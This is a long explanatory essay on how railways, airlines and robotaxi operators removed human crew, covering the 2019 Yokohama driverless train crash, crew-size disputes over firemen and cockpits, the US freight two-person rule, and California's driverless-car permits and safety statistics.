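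The last safeguard was at the terminus, which had about 24.5 meters of spare track and a signal that would brake a train running too far. These would have helped with an arriving train that failed to stop, as in Osaka. But the Yokohama train had already switched to the antenna at its outbound end, which was now at the back. The train hit the buffer when that antenna was 86 millimeters short of the section where it could pick up the signal.

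The two dispatchers in the control room could not prevent the collision either. They watched all the trains and stations and could stop any train remotely, but they had no alarm before this train left, and it hit the buffer about eight seconds after it started moving. They learned what had happened from an emergency brake indication, a passenger's call and the station staff.

### Would a driver have stopped it?

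The railway journalist Kiyoshi Umehara said in an article reposted by grape Japan that a driver would have noticed at once that something was wrong and stopped the train. The timing supports this. If the train gained speed steadily, then after four seconds it was moving at about 12 km/h and had covered only 7 of the 24.5 meters to the buffer. A driver who braked by then would probably have stopped short of it.

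The Safety Board similarly found that a railway expects the crew of a staffed train to notice backward running and make an emergency stop, while an unattended train needs equipment that detects it. The Yokohama trains were built for unattended operation, but their designers had used parts made for ordinary trains without adding equipment to detect backward running.

The wiring and the motor controls each had a good record elsewhere. The line's older trains also had separate wires for power and direction, but their motors had no memory, so a broken wire would have kept the train still. Ordinary trains could have motors with a memory, but their circuits did not power the motors without a direction command. The new trains combined the older trains' wiring with the ordinary trains' motor controls, which created a hazard that neither design had.

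Nobody was clearly responsible for finding the flaw. The railway believed the train manufacturer was responsible for the whole design, while the manufacturer believed each equipment supplier was responsible for the safety of its own device. The manufacturer also thought the motors used their memory only for braking, but the supplier had designed them to use it for acceleration too. The railway and the manufacturer held 32 design meetings without considering what would happen if the direction command failed.

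The wire's insulation, 0.4 millimeters thick, had worn through against a steel edge. Inspectors missed the damage because the wire lay in a bundle that was hard to see or reach. They had recorded the wiring as good at a monthly inspection 11 days before the accident.

### How Yokohama removed its staff again

The line reopened with drivers on June 4, three days after the crash. It ran about 60 percent of its usual trains, and they accelerated more slowly. The line could reopen this quickly because the trains still had driving controls.

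The ministry also told the six other companies with automatic trains of this kind to take special care where trains reversed direction. One of them already had attendants on its trains. The ministry brought the companies together with researchers to decide when each precaution could end. Papers for another ministry panel, MLIT's *「鉄道における自動運転技術検討会」第３回* (2019), give the dates.

| Date in 2019 | Yokohama | The six other companies |
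|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Drivers run the trains by hand | Extra watch at terminals |
| June 14 | No change | Platform watchers can leave, because a broken wire would keep these trains still |
| July 19 | Panel accepts the planned repairs | Extra monitoring from control rooms can end, because other faults would not cause a runaway either |
| August 31 | Automatic trains run with safety staff aboard | No change |
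| September 6 | Staff leave the trains, and watchers stand on the platforms at the terminals | No change |

Yokohama therefore had staff on its trains for 94 days, and for all but the last six they were driving. The condition for removing them was a list of four changes:

- A train could not leave if both direction wires were dead, and the ground equipment checked the wires that fed the motors.
- The motors would not run without a direction signal.
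- The emergency brake came on if the train moved while both wires were dead.
- The company removed a relay that let trains back up automatically to correct their position at a platform, because a fault in it could also have reversed a train.

The Railway Technical Research Institute judged the changes effective. Other companies already used similar protection. Ministry staff attended overnight tests in late August before automatic trains carried passengers again.

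This was a sensible way to bring people back, because drivers covered the missing protection until equipment could, and other lines did not have to put staff back on their trains for a fault they could show was harmless there. But the four changes addressed only one kind of accident. The Safety Board recommended more broadly that designers decide who is responsible for the whole system and analyze its hazards before starting work, then check the finished design against those hazards. It also asked the ministry to consider formally requiring this.

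### Washington, 2009

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metrorail train ran into the back of a stopped one near Fort Totten station. Nine people on the moving train died, including its operator, and 52 people went to hospital. The moving train was in automatic mode, and the operator's job was to monitor it. That arrangement is classed as GoA2, so the accident is not evidence of what happens when no staff are aboard.

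The track circuit that should have detected the stopped train failed. A spurious signal made the track appear empty, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The control system had first stopped the following train because another was ahead. When it no longer detected the train ahead, it signaled the following train to resume at up to 55 miles an hour. The trains collided 48 seconds later.

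The operator pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late. The NTSB also thought she had good reason to trust the system. It had probably stopped and restarted her train behind others many times, which encourages automation bias. A driver in Yokohama would have felt the train go the wrong way almost immediately, whereas the first sign of trouble the Washington operator could see was the train in front of her.

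The stopped train's operator was driving by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop properly at stations. His manual driving may have made the accident more likely. The faulty circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days, but a train that kept moving would be detected again when it reached the next circuit. This train entered the faulty section at about 25 miles an hour, though it was allowed 45, and stopped with its whole length inside. The NTSB noted that congestion could also have slowed an automatic train enough to stop there.

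Washington's return to manual driving is therefore harder to justify than Yokohama's. The faulty circuit failed to detect trains in either mode. Some manual drivers might have gone more slowly, or watched the track more closely because they were in charge, but they would have received the same permission to go 55 mph.

The case for caution was that nobody could be sure how many other circuits had the same problem. Two near-collisions in 2005 had involved a similar loss of detection, at a circuit that had been faulty since at least 1988. The transit authority wrote a better test after those incidents, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. While Yokohama had a particular wiring design to repair, Washington had to inspect equipment across its network and improve the organization that maintained it. After the accident, Washington expanded its testing, hired more safety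 staff and began developing a system to identify, in real time, trains that the circuits failed to detect. BTW Media describes the eventual change back as a "controlled return to automatic operation".

A 2021 collision in Kuala Lumpur is also easy to misclassify because it happened on a driverless line, but one of the trains was under manual control. Whether it counts as a driverless accident depends on whether accidents are sorted by line or by who was driving. With either label, readers could miss the important question of how the railway kept manual and automatic trains apart.

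### Are driverless metros safer?

Removing the driver could affect collisions, falls from platforms, door injuries and evacuations differently, and a single accident rate would combine these effects.

If driverless lines have fewer falls onto the track, platform doors are probably much of the reason. A driver can brake for someone on the track but can't keep people off it. Doors keep people off whether or not the train has a driver, so comparing a new driverless line with an old line that has drivers and open platforms would mostly measure the effect of the doors.

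The conversions in Paris and Nuremberg offer a better test. Line 1 in Paris got platform doors before it lost its drivers. Comparing falls before and after the doors were installed would show the effect of the doors, and comparing injuries before and after the drivers left would show the effect of removing them. Nuremberg's figures would show the combined effect of removing drivers and adding track sensors.

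For door injuries, the old figures from BART and the Lindenwold Line are little help, because both railways had an operator aboard.

The Yokohama accident provides some evidence on evacuation, but getting people out was much easier than it would have been after a crash between unstaffed stations. Station staff boarded the damaged train within about three minutes, and rescuers had removed all the injured by 8:56 p.m. The train had stopped beside a platform at Shin-Sugita, one of only three staffed stations on the line, and staff could open a platform gate to let people out.

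Serious collisions are too rare to show whether lines are safer with or without drivers. By June 2019, Japan's unattended lines had run for a combined total of about 165 years, counting from the ministry's start dates and excluding the line with attendants. If Osaka and Yokohama were the only serious collisions in that time, each line averaged one about every 80 years. But with only two accidents, a standard 95 percent range runs from one every 23 years to one every 680. Lines with drivers could average well above or below 80 years between serious collisions, and the difference could still be due to chance.

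Deaths are even rarer. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that defects in train control killed one passenger per billion carried. Lille's first line would take about 15 years to carry a billion people at its present ridership, and at that death rate it would have a better than one-in-three chance of having no such deaths in that time.

Driverless lines also tend to be newer, with modern signals and no road crossings. A good safety record is therefore stronger evidence that driverless trains are safe on lines with these features than that an older railway could safely remove its drivers without other changes.

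### Why some requirements came back and others did not

In Yokohama, drivers returned to the trains for only about three months because investigators found a specific fault and the railway could show that it had fixed it. The railway also had a strong reason to remove the drivers again, since it could run only 60 percent of its trains with them aboard. The six other companies answered the same safety question within weeks, so they took precautions only on platforms and in control rooms.

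Washington's trains had always carried operators, who resumed driving them. Manual driving continued for years because the problem extended well beyond one circuit. Having an operator in every cab also made it easier to leave the automatic system off.

None of these accidents led to a permanent ban on unattended trains. New York never revived its automatic shuttle after the 1964 fire, probably because the shuttle had saved so little money. BART kept the operators it already had after its 1972 overrun.

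Some railways have never accepted the risk of having nobody aboard. Tokyo Metro runs automatic trains on its Marunouchi and Namboku lines but keeps a driver on each one for emergencies. It gave this reason after the Yokohama accident, but it already had drivers on those trains before the accident.

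## How were disputes over crew size on locomotives and airliners settled?

Tokyo Metro's choice was between one person on a train and none, but American railroads and airlines have argued for longer about larger crews. When diesels replaced steam locomotives, railroads and unions disagreed over whether the engineer, who drives the train, still needed a fireman. Airlines and pilots later disagreed over whether the cockpit needed a third person. Both jobs eventually disappeared, but similar disputes continue over the second person on a freight train and the second pilot in an airliner.

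### Firemen without fires

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the boiler going while the engineer drove. A diesel has no fire to tend, but the fireman stayed in the cab as a second person who could watch the track and stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The railroads had agreed to this in 1937, when they owned few diesels. In 1949 a dispute over the firemen's staffing demands went to a presidential emergency board, which investigates a railroad dispute and recommends a settlement. The board's *PEB 070 Report* (Taylor, Lewis and Osborne) treated road and yard diesels as separate issues.

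By about 1959 the railroads had finished replacing steam locomotives, but they still employed tens of thousands of firemen, who no longer had fires to tend. The railroads called this featherbedding, or paying for unneeded work. Time reported a federal finding that train crews worked only 57 percent of the hours they were paid for in 1958, down from 64 percent in 1947. That figure also covers engineers, conductors and brakemen, so it is weak evidence about firemen in particular.

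Some states also had "full-crew" laws, which set a minimum crew size for trains. A railroad in one of these states needed both a new contract and a change in the law before it could run trains with smaller crews.

### A commission, then a binding award

In December 1960, President Eisenhower set up a Presidential Railroad Commission at the joint request of the railroads and five unions, according to Kennedy's *Statement by the President Upon Receiving Report of the Presidential Railroad Commission* (1962). It had five members each from the unions, the railroads and the public. According to Presidential Emergency Board 154's *PEB 154 Report* (1963), the commission worked for 13 months and held 96 days of hearings, and its public members rode trains to watch the crews.

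The union and railroad members quarreled so much that the public members wrote nearly all of the commission's report, according to Time's *Railroads*. The public members recommended gradually eliminating more than 40,000 firemen's jobs on freight trains and in yards, but they thought firemen still added a necessary margin of safety on fast passenger trains.

The distinction probably reflects who else was in the cab. The railroads argued that on freight trains the head brakeman also rode there and already gave the engineer whatever help the fireman did, so removing the fireman would still leave two people at the front. The court ruling *Bangor and Aroostook* summarizes this argument, which concerned duties. Neither the ruling nor *Time* gives accident rates for diesels with and without firemen, which would have tested the argument better.

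The commission wanted the railroads to eliminate most of the jobs by not replacing firemen who left. Firemen with less seniority would lose their jobs but receive up to 60 percent of their wages for three years. The railroads reluctantly accepted the report as a basis for negotiation. The unions refused, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963), and a national strike loomed in the spring of 1963. President Kennedy appointed an emergency board, which relied mainly on the commission's research, but the two sides still did not settle.

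Congress then passed *Public Law 88-108* (1963), which sent the dispute to an arbitration board. Congress had never before required arbitration to prevent a nationwide rail strike, according to a later emergency board's *PEB 177 Report*. The arbitrators decided that railroads could do without 90 percent of their freight and yard firemen, and kept the other 10 percent for unusual situations. They too chose attrition for most of the cuts.

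The award ran for only two years, as Judge Leventhal noted in later litigation over it. In 1966 the US Supreme Court held that the federal arbitration had not overridden Arkansas's full-crew laws. Strike threats continued, and in 1985 another presidential board found that diesels could run safely without firemen and recommended eliminating the remaining 5,000 or so jobs by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

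Those figures suggest that about 35,000 firemen's jobs disappeared between 1962 and 1985. The estimate is rough because the two boards may have counted different groups. Some of the jobs might have disappeared even without the award, as railroads changed their services.

### From three in the cockpit to two

The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how the number of people in American cockpits rose before it fell. In 1931 federal rules required a copilot only on larger aircraft, and most airliners had one pilot. In 1948, after a series of accidents involving four-engine aircraft, regulators required a flight engineer on any airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The first American jet airliners therefore had two pilots and an engineer.

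Weight was a crude measure of a crew's workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test. A manufacturer had to show that its proposed crew could fly the aircraft safely, given each person's tasks and how easily they could reach the controls. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

Airlines and pilots still disputed crew size after aircraft were approved. Most of the conflict was over the 737, on which the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, wanted a crew of three. In 1970 arbitrators gave United Airlines a three-person crew for the length of its next contract. In 1971 another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two, because it flew in good weather with little other traffic. In 1973 a third arbitrator chose a crew of three for Wien, finding its conditions more like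 United's. Wien's pilots went on strike when it cut the crew to two in 1977, and a presidential board got them to accept the change in 1979. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now says that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, but this conflicts with the task force's history.

In August 1980 the FAA approved a new version of the DC-9, the DC-9-80, to be flown by two pilots. ALPA objected and also wanted three-person cockpit crews on the forthcoming Boeing 757 and 767. In March 1981 President Reagan gave the question to a three-person task force with a 120-day deadline. Its members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research center; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. Unlike the railroad commission, the task force had no members representing either side.

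### The accident records

The task force collected records of 230 accidents on scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had listed a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
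| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 explained most of it. The rates also imply that the average flight with three crew lasted about twice as long as the average flight with two, which is why crew-related accidents appear more common with three crew per departure but less common per hour. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports.

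Earlier studies had reached firmer conclusions by choosing which accidents to count. The FAA had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews after excluding accidents it considered irrelevant to the crew. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria consistently, it removed another 50 accidents, and the two-person rate was slightly but not significantly higher than the three-person rate. ALPA complained that Boeing had included wide-body jets in the three-person group, but ALPA's own analysis added turboprops, which had more crew-related accidents, to the two-person group.

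McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The second claim is stronger than the first, since an analysis of only 74 crew-related accidents could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. But aircraft with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures in over 14 years, so a large difference would probably have shown up.

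Reports of smaller mistakes supported the pilots' case better. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews spotted another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37 percent of cases. That is about the share expected if each person were equally likely to see it first, and it does not show that the other two would have missed it. These reports were voluntary, and many did not state the size of the crew. But in another set of voluntary reports, three-person crews recorded more near-collisions per departure.

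### Workload and the pilots' objections

McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer of the DC-9-80, set out to show that two pilots could manage the plane. It listed their tasks and compared the time each took with the time available. The company and the FAA then flew the plane on typical airline routes in a "mini-airline" test. The flights included heavy traffic, late changes to landing procedures, equipment failures and a simulated collapse of one pilot. Cameras recorded the cockpit, and the pilots rated their workload.

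ALPA objected that the task analysis measured physical work but not mental effort, and that averages could hide short periods when the pilots had too much to do. It also criticized the FAA for using only test pilots in the flights and for not running full simulations with crews of two and three. It argued that more automation could give pilots more equipment to monitor and create more possible failures.

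The task force agreed that the tests had shortcomings, and recommended involving ordinary airline pilots in future approvals and making more use of simulators. But it found ALPA's own comparison weaker, because the union had counted duties in operating manuals, many of which crews carried out unhurriedly on the ground. The task force also doubted that anyone could measure the effect of a third crew member in a simulator, because training, experience and cockpit design would affect the results too. That may have been right, but it left the union with no practical way to prove its case.

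The task force found 59 cases of a crew member becoming incapacitated by sudden illness between 1971 and 1980, 49 on aircraft with three-person crews and 10 on aircraft with two-person crews. Larger crews had more people who could fall ill. None of the cases led to a fatal accident. Airlines had pilots eat different meals, and some trained each pilot to take over if the other twice failed to respond properly. The task force thought such training mattered more than a third crew member.

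It concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely, and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It expected that two would also be enough for the 757 and 767 if those aircraft passed their own tests. It also recommended keeping distractions such as passenger problems and unnecessary conversation out of the cockpit, whatever the crew size.

Two pilots are now standard on airliners. According to *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations*, they do the work that five people did in the jet airliners of the 1950s, with more help from the aircraft.

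### Two people on a freight train

American freight crews shrank too, from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. Most trains now have an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. A federal rule that took effect in June 2024 requires at least two people on most trains. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule by two votes to one on August 11, 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

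The rule lets freight railroads use one person if they meet certain conditions:

| Railroad and operation | What it must do to use one person |
|---|---|
| Small or regional, already doing so for two years when the rule took effect | Notify the government, adopt safety procedures and fit an alerter |
| Small or regional, starting now without hazardous materials | The same |
| Small or regional, starting now with hazardous materials | Submit a risk assessment and get approval |
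| One of the largest railroads | Submit a risk assessment and get approval |

An alerter is a modern device related to the deadman control. It sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for too long, and stops the train if the engineer still doesn't respond. A railroad that needs approval must show that a one-person crew would be at least as safe as a two-person crew, which is a version of the equivalence principle.

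The rule took more than a decade to produce. In July 2013 an oil train with a crew of one derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person rule in 2016 but admitted that it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were less safe. In 2019 it dropped the proposal for lack of evidence and tried to block state laws on crew size. Another appeals court threw out that decision in 2021.

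The FRA then reconsidered. It pointed to longer trains, some nearly three miles long, and to a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022. It also cited research on how engineers and conductors work together, and doubts about new automatic braking systems. One former engineer described a conductor who ran onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child on the track who had not responded to the horn and bell.

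The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, argued that the FRA was relying on substantially the same evidence it had found inadequate in 2019, and had not connected the newer trends to crew size. Her criticism is fair when applied to the accident figures. Single-person crews are unlikely to explain much of the increase, because all the mainline trains of the largest railroads already carried at least two people. The 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which Reuters links to the push for the rule, is also weak evidence about the effect of crew size, because that train had three people on board.

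The majority replied that an agency may act to prevent rare disasters without waiting for enough of them to prove its case with statistics. The stories about conductors show jobs that a lone engineer could not do without leaving the cab, such as setting hand brakes or separating cars to open a blocked crossing, but not how often doing these jobs prevents an injury or whether a worker in a truck could do them quickly enough.

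The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years but left out the wages of second crew members. According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court gave little weight to the railroads' predicted labor costs, partly because the railroads might still get approval for one-person crews. The two sides still disagree. The engineers' union, the BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule issued under President Biden. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* maintains that one-person crews have been running safely.

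### One pilot at the controls

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two ways to reduce cockpit crews further. In "extended minimum crew operations", two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot would operate the whole flight alone. EASA cites improving technology and the aviation industry's needs as its reasons.

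The Dutch aerospace center NLR led the research and reported in June 2025. It found that a level of safety equal to a normal crew's "can currently not be demonstrated" for the first and milder arrangement, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Today's cockpits could not adequately control the hazards of incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

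These hazards make each other worse. A drowsy pilot flying alone may miss a mistake, and nobody else is there to notice the drowsiness. Someone or something has to detect the trouble before the resting pilot can be called back, and that pilot then needs time to wake up and understand it. A train with an alerter can stop if its engineer collapses, but an aircraft has to keep flying until someone or something lands it.

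Experiments support the concern about cross-checking. In a simulator study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, crews of two used checklists more consistently and accurately than pilots working alone or with a reduced crew. They also kept the aircraft closer to its intended path.

AFM's headline goes further than EASA did. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency paused its work and said it would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. EASA wants "smart cockpits" that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognize security threats and provide an autonomous backup, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

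The 1981 findings on illness do not apply to cutting crews from two people to one, because they depended on a second pilot who could take control. The cut from three to two kept that backup.

### Why did some of these disputes end?

An independent panel researched the dispute over firemen for 13 months, but the unions rejected its 1962 report, and Congress had to impose a settlement that expired after two years. Attrition probably did more to end the dispute, because it protected most of the people already in the job and each retirement left the union with fewer firemen to defend.

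The 1981 task force could not impose a settlement, but it could draw on the airlines' 15 years of flying the DC-9 with two pilots. Most supporters of a third crew member did not claim that such flights were unsafe, and ALPA had conceded that a third person might one day be unnecessary. ALPA now accepts two pilots but opposes reducing the crew to one, which it calls "a risk not worth taking" in a paper quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

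The freight dispute has no comparable record. The courts decided whether the FRA had acted lawfully and explained itself reasonably, not whether two people are safer than one. In 2021 the lack of data counted against the agency's 2019 attempt to override state crew laws, but the agency still required two people in 2024. A future FRA could propose to change the rule again. A ruling or veto can leave the safety question unanswered, as with New York's subway conductors.

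The burden of proof also differed. By 1981 the FAA had already approved the DC-9-80 with a two-person crew, so the pilots had to show why it needed a third person. EASA started from a two-pilot crew and asked supporters of single-pilot flights to show that they would be equally safe. Those supporters cannot cite years of airline service as evidence, because no regulator will allow single-pilot service until they have shown that it is safe in some other way.

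Some small freight railroads already run trains with one person. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that accident reports record how many people were in the controlling cab. Researchers could use those reports to compare the safety of one-person and two-person crews if they also knew how many trains of each kind had run and matched them for speed, length, cargo and track. Otherwise, the short, slow trains on small railroads could make one-person crews look safer than they would be on a three-mile train.

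## How did driverless cars lose their safety drivers?

Companies did much of their early testing in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required safety drivers in test cars. No labor contract also required them, as one does for conductors on most New York subway trains. The DMV had the power to drop its requirement, and did so in 2018. In September 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Two months later the DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways.

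### From a test driver to an empty seat

California passed a law in 2012 to regulate self-driving cars, and the DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014. Every test car had to carry a trained driver. Companies had to register each car and driver, give the drivers a defensive driving course and have $5 million in insurance, according to Autoblog (2014). A one-year permit for 10 cars and 20 drivers cost $150.

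The DMV then had to decide what to allow after testing. Its draft of December 2015 would have required a licensed driver in every car. Google objected, because this would have ruled out the small car without a steering wheel that it was developing. The revised draft, California DMV (2016), provided for cars without a driver. It defined a "remote operator" as the person who engages the technology "but is not sitting in the vehicle".

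The California DMV formally proposed the rules in March 2017, held a public hearing in April, and published two more revisions that autumn. The state approved the rules on February 26, 2018, and the DMV began considering applications on April 2, according to the agency's timeline. The process took more than two years from the first draft and went through five published versions.

The 2018 rules replaced the person with a set of conditions, described by PropertyCasualty360 (2018) and Traffic Technology Today's *California DMV approves new rules for testing AVs without human drivers*:

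- Remote operators had to complete training, and a communication link had to connect them to the car.
- The company had to give the police a plan for dealing with the car.
- The car had to be able to display or send its owner's details after a collision.
- The company had to certify that the car could drive without a person in the conditions it was built for, and that it met industry standards against cyberattacks.
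- Before putting the car into regular use, the company had to certify that it had tested the car and was satisfied that it was safe.

Most of these conditions cover what a driver does after something goes wrong, such as calling for help or talking to a police officer. Regulators relied heavily on the company's own certification for the driving itself. The regional government in Nuremberg, by contrast, had independent assessors examine the automatic trains before passengers could board.

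### Separate permits for testing, deployment and fares

California lets a company remove the driver in stages. The DMV decides whether a car can be on the road without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company can use that car for a passenger service.

| Permit | Agency | Driver in the seat? | Can passengers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered testing | DMV | Yes | No |
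| Driverless testing | DMV | No | No |
| Deployment | DMV | Not if the permit covers driverless cars | Only with a CPUC permit too |
| Driverless pilot service | CPUC | No | No |
| Driverless deployment service | CPUC | No | Yes |

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside a testing program. Members of the public may ride in a test car, but only for free.

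Waymo received the first driverless testing permit in October 2018. In June 2022 Cruise, owned by General Motors, became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, initially at night and in part of the city. In August 2023, more than five years after the DMV had allowed cars with no one in the driver's seat, the CPUC let both companies charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco.

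These stages also give regulators a way to bring the driver back without banning the car.

### Tempe: a driver who was not watching

On March 18, 2018, three weeks after California approved its driverless rules, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In late 2016, California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company would not apply for a testing permit, and Uber had moved the cars to Arizona, which required much less.

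The car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

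Uber was therefore relying on the driver to brake. The National Transportation Safety Board found that her phone had been streaming a television show and that she had been looking down for most of the last few seconds before the crash. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to deal with automation bias. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

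The Tempe crash shows that requiring a human in the car gives little protection if nobody checks that the person is paying attention. The danger was ahead on the road but the driver was looking elsewhere, whereas the Washington train operator in 2009 could not see the danger until it was too late. The crash is poor evidence about cars with nobody in the driver's seat, because Uber's software was nowhere near ready to drive alone.

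Prosecutors still held the driver responsible. They decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### San Francisco: a car that moved after stopping

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody in it. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then began to pull over, which normally gets a damaged car out of traffic, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

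A human driver might not have avoided the first impact, but one who had just seen a person disappear under the front of the car would almost certainly not have driven on. Pulling over was a fail-safe response that suited most collisions, but it was terrible with a person under the car. Remote staff could not help because the car moved again within seconds, much as the Yokohama train hit its buffer before the dispatchers knew it had left.

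The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging.

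That omission mattered because the 2018 rules depended heavily on what companies told the DMV. The DMV accepted companies' own certifications, so it needed to trust them to report bad news.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the suspension restored the human-presence requirement for Cruise alone. The company never ran a driverless service again, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Because there had been no driver to prosecute, the company bore the penalties, which included a $1.5 million federal fine for incomplete crash reports.

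### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Suppose a car has the same small chance, p, of causing a failure on every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n miles without a failure, a company can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. A million failure-free miles would show only that failures happen less often than about three times per million miles.

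*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

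| What the company wants to show (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the second row is much higher because it allows for some failures and gives the company an 80 percent chance of detecting a modest improvement if one exists.

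Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They recommended simulations, tests of particular scenarios, and pilot programs that would let regulators learn as the cars came into use. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, nearly always with a person ready to take over. California's staged permits have since allowed something like the pilot programs Kalra and Paddock recommended.

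The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The miles must also resemble those the car will drive in future, since driving only on easy roads would make the record look better. They must also come from essentially the same car. Companies update their software often, so a strict statistician might discard the miles driven before a major update.

California's mileage minimum is far too small to show that a car is safe. Since April 2026, the DMV has required 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can deploy an ordinary-sized car. By Waymo's benchmark, an average human driver is involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles on city streets, so most human drivers would complete both stages without an injury crash. Testing over that distance can reveal frequent faults, but evidence about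 rare ones has to come from other sources.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. But at least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the fall of 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe. In both crashes, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. That does not make the Waymo responsible, but the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths regardless of fault.

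If those were the only two deaths, Waymo's rate would be about 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent upper bound of 2.3. Mileage alone still can't show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than the national human rate, because the true rate could be much lower or about twice as high.

Injuries are common enough to compare:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
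|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

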